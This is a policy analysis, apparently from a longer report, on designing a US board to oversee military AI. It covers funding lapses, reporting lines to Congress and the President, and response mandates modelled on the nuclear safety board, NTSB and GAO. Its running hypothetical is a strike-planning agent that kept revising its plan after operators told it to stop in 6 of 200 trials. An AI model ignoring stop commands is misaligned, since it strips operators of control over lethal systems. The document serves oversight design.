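A continuing resolution, or temporary funding law, can prevent a new board from starting work. The current one bars new programmes unless Congress has written in an exception, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the appropriations committee, expects another continuing resolution lasting until February or March. If it contains the same rule and the defence authorization act creates the AI board this December, the board could not hire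 anyone before then. Its supporters should ask for an exception, known as an anomaly, in the next continuing resolution. The White House has already sent Congress its own list of requested anomalies, which includes money for missile defence.

In a shutdown, agencies must stop most work that depends on annual appropriations. Staff who protect life or property may continue, usually without pay until the shutdown ends. Reviewing test records would probably not qualify. But the strike-planning agent could stay in use, because military operations continue.

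When funding lapsed in the autumn of 2025, the agency responsible for the nuclear weapons plants sent home most of its federal staff while its contractors kept working. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2026) wrote to the Energy Secretary that some contractors carried on significant work with little day-to-day federal oversight. DNFSB maintained its own oversight throughout, and it treats its on-site inspectors as exempt from shutdown furloughs. The law establishing the AI board could also exempt a few analysts who monitor systems already in use.

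That shutdown lasted 43 days. A $3 million reserve would have covered it with about $1.6 million to spare, but the staff would also have needed access to a secure room. A board that rents its classified workspace from the sponsor may lose that access during a funding lapse, so the lease should guarantee it.

Three months of savings is enough for interruptions that end on their own or disputes that a court settles quickly. The consumer bureau, for example, made a new request for money about two months after its November 2025 warning. But the foreign aid groups were still waiting for a final answer more than a year after the money was due to expire. A reserve for a dispute that long would have to hold at least a full year's budget, and appropriators would quickly notice $12 million in unspent money.

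## Choosing who receives the reports

A board with money and a quorum can still achieve nothing if its reports go only to people who don't want to act on them. Suppose the hypothetical AI board's staff find in the test records that, in 6 of 200 trials, the strike-planning agent kept revising its plan after the operator told it to stop. The command intends to field the agent in six weeks.

### Four reporting lines

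| Recipient | What it can do | Why it might act | How the report can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Fix the software, repeat the trials or ask for a delay | It will have to deal with failures in service | The manager marks the problem as solved and tells nobody senior |
| Head of the deploying agency | Stop the fielding or require a human check | The head answers for accidents | Staff reduce it to a line in a briefing, or a security review never ends |
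| President | Give orders to every agency | A serious failure would damage the administration | It stays in confidential White House files |
| Congress | Hold hearings, demand documents, attach conditions to money | Members can gain by exposing a failure, especially under the other party's President | A committee chair leaves it in the safe and holds no hearing |

The programme office, which manages the agent's development, can act fastest. The U.S. Code accordingly requires the Pentagon's operational test director, who oversees trials of new weapons under realistic conditions, to report safety concerns promptly to the programme manager. But the manager also has the most to lose from a delay, because the January 2026 strategy rewards speed. The programme office should receive every report on its system but never be the only recipient.

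The head of the deploying agency can overrule the manager, but only if the report gets through. Officials between the board and the Secretary may want to review and edit it first. In 1994, Congress addressed this problem for the test director by letting the director communicate with the Secretary and Deputy Secretary without any other official's approval, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

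Congress usually has to pass a law to stop a single system, so a warning that needs an answer in six weeks should not go to Congress alone. But Congress can compare the board's findings with the administration's account of them. In 1998 it told an advisory panel on vocational education to send its analysis straight to congressional committees, as Richardson (2019) recounts in *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*. The panel found that vocational courses raised students' earnings but did not improve their academic results. The White House budget office drew on the same evidence, rated the programme "ineffective" and called for ending it. Because the committees had the panel's report, they could see that the budget office had based its verdict on only one of the two outcomes.

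### The President's Intelligence Advisory Board

The best-known advisory body that reports to the President is the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose predecessor Eisenhower set up in 1956. It has up to 16 members from outside government, who advise the President on how well the intelligence agencies do their work. One of its committees, the Intelligence Oversight Board, tells the President about intelligence activities that may be illegal. The board exists by executive order, so a President who finds it useless or annoying can close it. Carter did so in 1977, and Reagan revived it in 1981.

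The board can have a large effect when a President wants it to. In 1999, after allegations of Chinese spying, President Clinton asked it to examine security at the nuclear weapons laboratories. He published its scathing report that June, and within months Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration, which later rescued JASON.

By contrast, the public could not read the board's 1990 report on the war scare of 1983 until 2015. Soviet leaders had feared that a NATO exercise might be cover for a nuclear attack, and the board concluded that American intelligence had not taken those fears seriously enough. President George H. W. Bush may have acted on the report in private, but outsiders had no way to check for 25 years.

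An AI board on this model could tell the President about the six failed trials without embarrassing the command. If the command fielded the agent anyway, Congress would not know that anyone had objected.

### The Pentagon's test director

Concurrent reporting means sending a report to Congress and the agency at the same time, with no prior clearance of its content. The Pentagon's test director has worked under a version of this rule for decades. Congress created the post in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The director's annual report goes at the same time to the Secretary of Defense, two under secretaries, the heads of the military services and Congress.

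The services can comment on the director's report but cannot block it. Since an amendment in the 2020 defence act, the director must ask for their comments but may issue the report without any that arrive late, according to the procurement website Wifcon's record of the change, *Modification of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation Report*. The U.S. Code also allows the service secretaries to send Congress their own report within 45 days of the director's. An agency that disagrees with a finding can therefore respond without delaying it.

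Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President may remove the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. This is a precedent for the similar duty suggested for the AI board.

One weakness was that a 2016 amendment required annual reports only until January 2021, as Wifcon's *Revision to Distribution of Annual Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* shows. The duty is still in force, but an AI board shouldn't have to ask Congress to renew its right to report.

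Even a report that arrives on time may not change the decision. A month before the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter, the test director found serious shortcomings in the aircraft. The public saw a redacted version of the report only after a watchdog group filed a records request, according to Defense Daily.

### What the 2025 staffing cut did to the reports

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributed the decision to an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

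Sources disagree about how many people the office had before the cut. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the total at 94, which makes the cut about half. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO later counted 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, before the reduction to 30. A breakdown by subject area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 positions before the cut. It shows a partial recovery, from 30 positions in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026.

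The office's list of programmes to oversee fell from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO says several factors contributed, so the staffing cut may not explain the whole drop. The remaining officers told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were more likely to reach troops. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order stopped the support contract of the organisation that managed the data.

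The order also removed the deputy directors, who ranked roughly equal to two-star generals, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Lower-ranking officers took on the deputies' jobs alongside their own, so a service that disliked a finding had less reason to listen to the person who presented it.

Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that shrinking the Pentagon's test office could speed up fielding, but that the Pentagon might lose its independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). Speed is a real benefit if the office had been duplicating the services' own work. But as of May 2026 the Pentagon had given no analysis to support the reorganisation, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

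The test director's office (DOT&E) still published its annual report, but late. The law sets a deadline of 31 January, and the cover of the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March. An official temporarily performing the director's duties signed it. The delay is weak evidence of damage, because the 43-day government shutdown also fell in the period when staff would normally prepare the report.

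On 30 July 2026 the office then removed links to annual reports going back 25 years, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to read them. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). AI does make it easier to combine scattered facts, but the reports had been public for years and POGO has put copies online, so removing the old ones protects little. The argument is stronger for future reports, although whenever the director sends Congress a restricted report, the law also requires an unclassified version with no controls on its distribution.

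Congress responded with letters, a new legal duty and an audit. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth to reverse the cut in June 2025, according to Senator Warren's office (2025). That October, she and Representative Donald Norcross called the cut "dangerous" (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office*, 2025). In December, section 904 of the defence authorization act required the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. The explanatory statement for the 2026 appropriations act gave the office 60 days to report on the effects of the reorganisation. Like the conference report that mentioned JASON's umbrella contract, the statement is not law, and the office had not reported by May.

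After GAO published its audit in June, Warren and Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions to answer by 26 August and asked him to restore the reports. Of these steps, only Section 904 could rebuild the office, but it lets the Secretary who made the cut decide how much money is enough. An AI board with the test director's reporting rights but no money of its own could lose staff in the same way.

### The seven-day letter and other blocked reports

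Inspectors general have a faster route to Congress for emergencies. One who finds "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them to the agency head immediately. The agency head then has seven calendar days to send the report, known as a seven-day letter, to Congress with any comments.

The agency head cannot lawfully withhold the letter from Congress, but has a week to prepare a defence. In October 2019 the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency used the procedure because the agency's chief of staff would not cooperate fully with his office. The agency's head sent the letter to Congress about a week later with a rebuttal.

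A similar procedure failed in the summer of 2019. A separate law covers "urgent concerns" in the intelligence agencies and also gives the agency head seven days to forward a complaint to Congress. On 26 August Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, sent Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Atkinson had judged it credible and urgent. Maguire consulted the Justice Department, which advised that the complaint did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern, and he did not forward it by the deadline.

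On 9 September Atkinson told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The committees received it on 25 September, 23 days after the deadline. Trump fired Atkinson the following April. A dispute over one definition was enough to hold the complaint back, so the Justice Department did not need to challenge Congress's right to it. The AI board's law should therefore let the board's members decide what counts as urgent, and let the chair tell Congress that a report exists even while an agency disputes its release.

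Only inspectors general can send the seven-day letter, so the AI board would need its own version. The board could instead ask the Pentagon's inspector general to send one, but that office is also vulnerable. Trump dismissed its head and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025.

A blocked estimate from 2003 shows why secure tenure isn't enough. While Congress debated prescription drug coverage for older Americans, its budget office put the cost at $395 billion over ten years. Richard Foster, the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, estimated $551 billion. Richardson describes how the agency's administrator stopped Foster from giving Congress his figures. The House first passed its bill by one vote. Foster could legally be fired only for good cause, but he had no guaranteed way to get his estimates to Congress.

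### Can Congress tell officials to bypass the President?

Under administrations of both parties, the Justice Department has objected since at least 1977 to direct reports to Congress that bypass the President. It argues that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must be able to supervise subordinates, including what they tell Congress. It also argues that the President must control the release of classified and privileged information.

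Congress tested it in 2007 with unusually strict wording. It told the chief privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security to report directly to Congress "without any prior comment or amendment" by the department or the White House budget office. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Direct Reporting Requirement in Section 802(e)(1)* (2008) interpreted those words in three steps:

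- Officials could review a draft, because the law mentioned only comments and amendments.
- They could comment on it too, if the final report did not reflect their comments.
- If the President's reviewers wanted changes, the privacy officer had to be free to make them, and the law gave way.

In March 2008, seven months after the President signed the law, the department told Congress it would not enforce the ban, although no court had ruled on it.

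In 1982 the Office of Legal Counsel weakened a milder clause, which required the head of the Federal Aviation Administration to send Congress certain documents concurrently. The office decided that "concurrently" applied only to final documents, so the agency head's superiors could edit the drafts first.

President Trump raised the objection again in March 2020. Congress had told a new inspector general for pandemic spending to report "without delay" any agency that unreasonably refused to provide information. When Trump signed the law, he wrote in the White House's *Statement by the President* that he would not treat the requirement as permission to report without presidential supervision. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had helped write the law, warned in a letter that Trump's position could weaken inspectors general's independent contact with Congress (Senator Grassley's office,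 2020).

The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Objections to Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery Reporting Requirements* (2020) gives several answers to such objections. A signing statement tells officials how the President reads a law, but cannot cancel any part of that law. In 1789 the first Congress ordered the Treasury Secretary to report to either house. In 1978 the House argued that the Justice Department's position would prevent Congress from demanding reports even from agency heads. As of May 2020, courts had used the President's duty to see that the laws are carried out to strike down limits on dismissal, but never laws unrelated to dismissal.

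Past practice also supports Congress's position. Richardson counted more than forty provisions that let agencies or officials report independently of the White House. One lets a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, make recommendations to Congress after informing the Secretary of Defense. If the President's power over the armed forces ruled out direct reporting, that provision would likely have been among the first to be struck down.

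*Slaughter* probably strengthened the objection, because the majority relied on the President's "general administrative control", a phrase the Justice Department has used to argue against direct reporting since 1977. But *Slaughter* was about dismissals, and a reporting clause leaves the President free to contradict the report and dismiss its author. The 2008 opinion also relied on the privacy officer's broad power to make and carry out policy, which an advisory board lacks.

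The objection is most persuasive when a report contains military secrets, and weak when applied to an unclassified statement that the board recommends delaying a system. A drafter should separate the recommendation from the secret details so that a dispute over the details cannot hold up the recommendation. Placing the board in the legislative branch would avoid most of the argument about subordinates, though the agency would still control the secrets.

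Courts may never settle the matter, because appeals courts have generally left Congress to enforce its own demands for reports, according to the Congressional Research Service. Whether a reporting clause works therefore depends on whether officials comply when the President tells them to ignore it, and whether Congress will cut funding or hold up nominations if they don't.

### Candour or a public record

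At a Senate hearing in 1973, Roy Ash, President Nixon's budget director, made the practical case against direct reporting. He said Congress should hear from the executive branch after the President had spoken "with one voice". A President who hears objections privately can resolve them before the agencies take public positions.

Reporting to Congress may also make people less candid with the board. An engineer who expects a congressional committee to read her doubts may share fewer of them, and the command may hand over finished test reports but keep the raw logs. A board that reports only to the President is more likely to hear about the six failed trials early, from people who trust it to be discreet.

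For a board that reviews a deploying agency, having its findings on record is worth some loss of candour. If the command withholds logs, the board can say so in its report and Congress can ask for them, whereas no one else will know to ask about a private warning that the President ignores. The board can limit the loss of candour by keeping interview notes and the names of junior staff out of its reports. Its right to see test records should be written into law anyway, so that access does not depend on goodwill.

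The board should therefore report to the Secretary and Congress at the same time, with a copy to the programme office. It should also be able to write to the President when a problem affects several agencies or the Secretary is part of it.

### Writing the concurrent-reporting clause

A law that requires reports to be sent to all recipients at the same time has to define when a report is final. Otherwise the agency could keep a report in draft indefinitely, as the 1982 reading of "concurrently" would allow. The law should make a report final when a majority of the members approve it, and require the chair to send it to every recipient that day.

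The ban on prior clearance should allow a short check. A total ban on comments risks the same response as the privacy officer's law. A more carefully worded 1975 law on nursing programmes let the White House budget office review a report but said that the office "may not revise the report or delay its submission". The AI board could give the agency 15 days to point out factual errors and classified passages before the members vote. The members would decide which factual corrections to accept. Like financial regulators' submissions to Congress, the report should also state that its views are not necessarily the President's.

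The agency then needs a deadline for its comments. Thirty days after transmission is reasonable, and it matches the time the 1978 compromise gave agency heads to pass on inspectors general's regular reports unchanged. The agency gains nothing by missing the date, because the board's report has already gone out. These comments are optional, and a duty to answer each recommendation is a separate protection.

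The clause should name the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers, because "Congress" is too vague. It should require delivery to both the chair and the most senior minority-party member of each committee, since a chair from the President's party may prefer to leave an awkward report unread. Warren and Norcross were both in the minority when they questioned the cuts to the test office.

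Classified findings belong in an annex that the committees store in their secure offices, where members and cleared staff can read it. The main report should give the recommendation and as much of the reasoning as secrecy allows. For the most sensitive programmes, the clause could limit access to the annex to each committee's chair and senior minority member.

In 1998 the Justice Department told Congress that a bill letting intelligence employees take classified evidence of misconduct to Congress on their own judgement was unconstitutional, but it accepted another that sent complaints through an inspector general and the agency head. Under the second bill, the agency head could withhold information "in the exceptional case" to protect vital interests, and had to give the intelligence committees the reasons promptly (*Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures*, 1998). The AI board's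 law could let the Secretary personally withhold a passage from the annex on the same terms, with written reasons due within seven days. The Secretary should not be able to withhold the recommendation or the fact that the report exists.

These periods are too long for an emergency. Suppose the board gives the command its draft on 1 March, six weeks before the strike-planning agent enters service on 12 April. The 15-day check ends on 16 March, and if the members vote that day, the command's comments are due on 15 April, three days after the agent enters service. The law could shorten the check to three days and the comment period to seven for findings that the members vote to call urgent. Congress and the Secretary would then have the report on 4 March and the command's comments by 11 March, leaving a month to decide. The staff should tell the programme office about the six trials as soon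 as they find them.

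## Requiring the agency to answer

The 30-day comments described in the previous section are optional. The command could receive the finding about the six failed trials, not reply, and field the strike-planning agent on schedule. A response mandate legally requires an agency to answer a recommendation in writing by a deadline. The agency may still reject the recommendation, but an official has to put the rejection on record.

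Congress wrote an unusually detailed version of this requirement in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a history that the Library of Congress prepared under an agreement with the board, reports that some policymakers feared a full regulator would slow weapons production so much that it amounted to "unilateral disarmament". As a compromise, Congress gave the board power only to advise, and required the Secretary of Energy to answer its advice but allowed the Secretary to reject it. The Pentagon has similar worries about delay today, so supporters of an AI board will probably have to accept a similar compromise.

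### The nuclear safety board's procedure

The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* sets out the steps:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft, with its data and analysis, at least 30 days before it issues the recommendation. The Secretary has 30 days to comment and may ask for more time.
2. The board sends the final recommendation and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, along with the Secretary's related letters. The public has 30 days to comment.
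3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary tells the board in writing whether he or she accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part, and what the department will do. The board can allow up to 45 more days. The department publishes the answer.
4. If the Secretary rejects any part, the board must reaffirm or revise its recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, which the department publishes with reasons and reports to six congressional committees.
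5. For whatever the Secretary accepts, the department sends the board an implementation plan within 90 days of publishing the final decision. It can take another 45 days if it tells the board and the committees why.
6. The department completes the plan within a year, or tells the committees why it needs longer and when it will finish.

Congress added the draft stage in 2013. It spares the department from answering a recommendation based on a factual mistake, but it also gives officials a month to argue with the board before the public knows about the problem. Publishing the Secretary's letters discourages crude written pressure on the board.

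A recommendation about "an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety" skips the first four steps. The board sends it to the Secretary of Energy and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy advises the President, who decides whether to accept the recommendation. The board makes the recommendation public and sends it to the committees, and the President tells the committees what he decided and why. The law requires most of this to happen "promptly" but doesn't set a number of days.

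The law has two main exceptions. First, the department does not have to publish classified information, but the Secretary must still answer the board and report to Congress. Second, the Secretary can decide that a recommendation is impracticable for budgetary reasons, or that it would affect the department's ability to meet the yearly requirements for the nuclear stockpile. The Secretary then reports that decision to the President and the committees. The law doesn't require the Secretary to include a cost estimate. A law creating an AI board should, because almost any fix is impracticable once an office has spent its money on something else.

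The Secretary's 45 days and the 90 days for the plan both run from publication in the Federal Register. The law makes an exception for classified recommendations but gives no other starting date for those too secret to publish. The nuclear board can publish much of its work because the subject is often something like fire protection or ventilation. Many of the AI board's recommendations would be classified, and a department looking for an excuse could argue that the deadlines had never started to run. The AI board's law should count every period from the day the recipient gets the document.

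### How long an answer can take

If the Secretary accepts a recommendation at once, the periods add up to 30 + 45 + 90 + 365 = 530 days. If the Secretary rejects it but accepts it after the board reaffirms it, the total is 560 days. The two 45-day extensions can add another 90 days. These totals exclude the time the board takes to reaffirm, delays in publication and extra time for comments on the draft.

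On this timetable, if the hypothetical AI board gave the command its draft on 1 March, it could issue the recommendation on 31 March. If it published the same day, the command's answer would be due on 15 May, more than a month after the strike-planning agent entered service. The plan would be due on 13 August, and the command would have until August of the following year to carry it out.

In 2026 the leading developers were releasing new frontier models every few months. If releases come four months apart, there would be four in 530 days, and the January strategy calls for putting each new model in service within 30 days. The agent would probably be running on a different model by the time the command had finished its plan.

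The nuclear board's periods suit buildings that stand for decades. The table proposes shorter periods for the AI board and keeps the previous section's 15-day and three-day checks of the draft.

| Step | Nuclear safety board | AI board, ordinary finding | AI board, urgent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency checks the draft | 30 days | 15 days | 3 days |
| Agency accepts or rejects | 45 days | 30 days | 7 days |
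| Board reaffirms or revises | No limit | 15 days | 3 days |
| Agency makes its final decision | 30 days | 15 days | 7 days |
| Agency sends a plan | 90 days | 30 days | 7 days |
| Agency completes the plan | 365 days | 120 days | By the date in the plan |
| Total if accepted at once | 530 days | 195 days | 17 days, plus the repair |
| Total if first rejected, then accepted | 560 days, plus the board's time | 225 days | 27 days, plus the repair |

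The first deadline is for a decision, so a programme office that can't repeat 200 trials in a week could still meet it by accepting the finding and giving a date for new trials. For ordinary findings, the board could allow one extension of 15 days.

Even 195 days is longer than the likely gap between models. The law should therefore apply an accepted recommendation to every new version of the system until the board closes the recommendation. Otherwise the command could install a new model in the strike-planning agent and declare the old finding obsolete without checking whether the new agent stops when the operator tells it to.

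### What the Energy Department did with three recommendations

Offenhauer found that the Secretaries of Energy accepted every formal recommendation the nuclear board made in its first twenty years and drew up a plan for each. In April 2011 the board reaffirmed a recommendation, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010–1* (2011). The law requires that step only after a rejection, so the department must have turned down at least part of the recommendation.

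The Department of Energy then rejected a recommendation outright in September 2019. *In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation* (2019), by the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch, described this as the first such refusal. The board had asked for stronger protection at plants in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. It thought an accident there could cause radiation sickness or death in a significant number of people.

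The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Notice of Availability of the Report* (2020) gives the department's reasons. Officials argued that they had already started or finished what the board wanted, so a formal response would duplicate the work. The board agreed that this work addressed the right problems but doubted that it would fully deal with the danger to workers. It reaffirmed the recommendation on 5 December 2019. Gordon-Hagerty, the head of the nuclear agency, refused it again on 3 January 2020, one day before the deadline. The notice did not appear in the Federal Register until 11 June, because the law sets no deadline for publishing a final decision.

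The refusal may have been reasonable. In *RFBA by Board Member Roberson to send Recommendation 2019-2 Reaffirmation Letter* (Hamilton, 2019), the board's own chairman voted against reaffirming the recommendation and called it unnecessary. The department also added controls at the tritium plants that reduce the danger from fires, lifting accidents and vehicle impacts, according to its latest annual report to Congress (Department of Energy, 2026). The board's pressure may have helped, or the department may have finished the work it had promised anyway. Counting accepted recommendations would make the episode look like a failure for the board.

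The next case, Recommendation 2020-1, shows that the deadlines do little to constrain the department. *DNFSB Gives Energy Dept. More Time to Reply* (Leone, 2020) reports that in February 2020 the board advised the department against planned changes to its nuclear safety rules. The department took all 90 days it had to answer. It rejected eight of the recommendation's 11 elements and partially accepted the other three, according to Exchange Monitor's *Energy Dept. Changes to Main Nuke Safety Management Reg*.

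The Department of Energy published the final version of the disputed rule in October 2020, while the board was still considering its reply. Nothing in the procedure prevented this. The board then made matters worse by taking until 1 June 2021, almost a year after the department's answer, to revise and reaffirm its recommendation.

The dates in the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements* show what happened next:

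| Step | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision after reaffirmation | 30 days | 99 days |
| Publication of the final decision | No limit | 72 days |
| Implementation plan after publication | 135 days with the extension | 220 days |

The plan arrived on 27 June 2022, 857 days after the recommendation. The department missed two deadlines but faced no legal penalty because the law does not provide for one.

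The reaffirmation was still worth sending, because a recommendation that stays open can outlast the officials who first refused it. By June 2021 the country had a new President and a new Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, who accepted the revised recommendation. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2022) found her plan consistent with that acceptance, although it still had reservations about parts of the department's approach.

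Carrying out the plan has taken even longer. The legal limit was one year, which ended in June 2023, but by October 2024 the department had completed only 11 of the plan's 17 milestones. It then reported delays to three deliverables, and in May 2026 it reported that work on standards and directives was "on pause to address Executive Orders". The board is badly placed to object because four of its five seats are vacant.

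The third case moved slowly even though the department agreed with the board. In January 2022 the board wrote to the department about safety problems in moving nuclear material around the Los Alamos laboratory. In September the department replied that it agreed and planned to act. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2023-01* (2024), it then dealt with only part of the problem and failed to make the laboratory take timely interim precautions. The board had to issue a formal recommendation in January 2024, two years after its first letter.

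Granholm accepted this recommendation in full, but the department asked for extra time to answer and in August took another extension for the plan (Department of Energy, 2024). It sent the plan on 7 October, more than eight months after the recommendation. By the end of September 2025, the department reported that it had delivered one of the six items, while another depended on the paused work on standards.

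### The transport board, the auditors and Parliament

Other duties to answer leave out the second round, in which the adviser can reaffirm its advice and force a final decision.

| Who makes the recommendation | Who must answer | Deadline | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety board | Secretary of Energy | 45 days from publication | Published, unless classified |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Goes into a free public database |
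| Government Accountability Office | Head of the agency | 180 days | Goes to congressional committees, including appropriators |
| UK parliamentary committee | The government | Two months | Published |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the Secretary of Transportation to tell the NTSB whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all. The answer must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. For recommendations about airlines, the Secretary also sends Congress a yearly report that explains missed dates. Congress repealed the requirement for a second yearly report, on the progress of regulations, in 2024, so reporting duties can be lost even when no one is trying to weaken the body they support.

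The law requires only the Secretary of Transportation to answer NTSB recommendations within 90 days. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB addressed its 50 recommendations to the Army and the Defense Department as well as to transport officials, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The 90-day duty does not cover either military body. If the AI board's law named only the Secretary of Defense, an intelligence agency outside the Pentagon could likewise leave the board's recommendations unanswered. The AI board's law should require a reply from the head of any agency that receives a recommendation.

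An agency's duty to answer recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is tied to its budget requests. Under the U.S. Code, the agency head must tell GAO and the relevant committees within 180 days what action the agency has taken or plans to take. The agency must also include this statement in its first request for appropriations after that. The *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019) also requires agencies to report outstanding recommendations in their yearly budget justifications, so an appropriations committee can see them alongside the agency's request for funding.

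By convention, British departments are expected to reply within two months to House of Commons select committees, which examine the work of each ministry. A department that replies late risks an awkward hearing but breaks no law. This works fairly well where ministers sit in Parliament and face the committee's members there. American cabinet secretaries do not sit in Congress, so a drafter should not rely on a convention.

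### Whether answers change what agencies do

The Energy Department does answer the nuclear board. In fiscal year 2025 it dealt with 181 requests for information, handed over more than 3,000 documents and took part in 12 meetings or briefings. These figures measure effort, and the department can reply in full without changing anything. In December 2024, for example, the board asked for the department's plans to move older facilities to a newer standard for safety analysis. The department replied in June 2025 that it had no department-wide schedule and considered the existing methods acceptable.

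The transport board's figures come closer to measuring action, because the NTSB judges for itself whether a recipient has done enough. In 2025 it closed 113 recommendations as acceptably handled and 12 as unacceptably handled, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That makes 90 per cent acceptable. (A web page, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, gives 67 and nine for the same year, apparently because it counts differently.)

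The 90 per cent figure excludes recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations for which the NTSB considered the response unacceptable. The road safety agency had 62, the Federal Aviation Administration 60 and the Federal Railroad Administration 38. These built up over many years, so they can't simply be added to one year's closures. But an agency can keep its failures out of the closure rate indefinitely by never refusing a recommendation outright. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports that a journalism centre found the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on just five of 81 recommendations.

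The NTSB's report also shows that, of the 33 recommendations to the Transportation Department and its agencies that the NTSB closed in 2025, 27 had an acceptable outcome, or 82 per cent. For all other recipients, including states, companies and trade associations, the figure was 86 of 92, or 93 per cent, though most of them have no comparable duty to reply. The comparison is rough, because a regulator may need years to write a rule while a manufacturer can change its manual in months, so the department's lower rate doesn't show that the duty does harm. But there is no sign in these figures that a duty to answer is enough to produce action.

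In the Washington collision, for example, the NTSB listed the aviation agency's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on collision avoidance as a contributing factor. After the crash, the Transportation Secretary acted immediately on urgent recommendations about the airspace, but action on the rest has been slower. In July 2026, six months after the final report, the NTSB's chairwoman complained that the country was no closer to addressing many of the serious safety gaps (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). She was lobbying Congress to pass a bill at the time, and she credited Congress with "significant, historic steps".

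GAO has the best record. Legis1 reported that by January 2026, agencies had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* lists 2,148 proposals since 2011 for saving money and removing duplication. Congress and agencies had fully addressed 1,538 of these and partially addressed 124, which together also make up 77 per cent.

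GAO decides what counts as implemented, and its total includes both small changes in procedure and large reforms. The five-year wait is a bigger problem for an AI board. If a recommendation about the strike-planning agent took five years to carry out, GAO would count it as a success even though the command had long since stopped using that version of the agent.

A British study found a lower figure. In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London examined seven select committees from 1997 to 2010. They compared recommendations with the government's replies and later policy, and interviewed people who had worked on both sides. The government accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations and implemented a similar share. It was more likely to adopt small changes, but about a third of the proposals for significant change also succeeded.

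The study cannot establish that the committees caused those changes, because a government may accept a proposal it was already planning to carry out. The study may also miss some of the committees' influence, because a list of recommendations would not record what officials do in anticipation of scrutiny. Interviewees described officials who considered, while still drafting a policy, how they would defend it in front of a committee. An AI board could similarly lead a programme manager to test the stop command more thoroughly because the board will ask about it.

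Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) covers bodies more like the AI board. Tama, a political scientist, compared roughly fifty American commissions on national security and studied several in detail through interviews and documents. He found that commissions had more influence when they followed a crisis and when they had a narrow remit. After a crisis, officials want to be seen to act, and a respected panel gives them a proposal they can adopt quickly.

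A crisis also makes reform more likely without a commission, so it is hard to separate the commission's effect from that of the crisis. And most commissions write one report and disband, whereas the AI board would advise the same officials for years. Still, Tama's finding suggests that some of a standing board's warnings will get attention only after an accident. A dated record of what the board recommended and how the agency answered would then be valuable.

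Advisers often know what an agency will accept, and they can raise any of these success rates by asking for nothing else. Suppose one AI board makes ten easy recommendations and the agency accepts nine. A second board makes five easy recommendations and five difficult ones, and the agency accepts all the easy ones and two of the others. The first board's rate is 90 per cent and the second's is 70, but the second has won two changes that the agency would have preferred to avoid. The nuclear board's perfect record in its early decades may partly reflect this kind of caution.

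Tracing what happened to each of the board's ten most serious findings would therefore be a fairer test of the board than its acceptance rate. Congress shouldn't judge the board by that rate, and neither should the Government Accountability Office in its review in the charter's eighth year.

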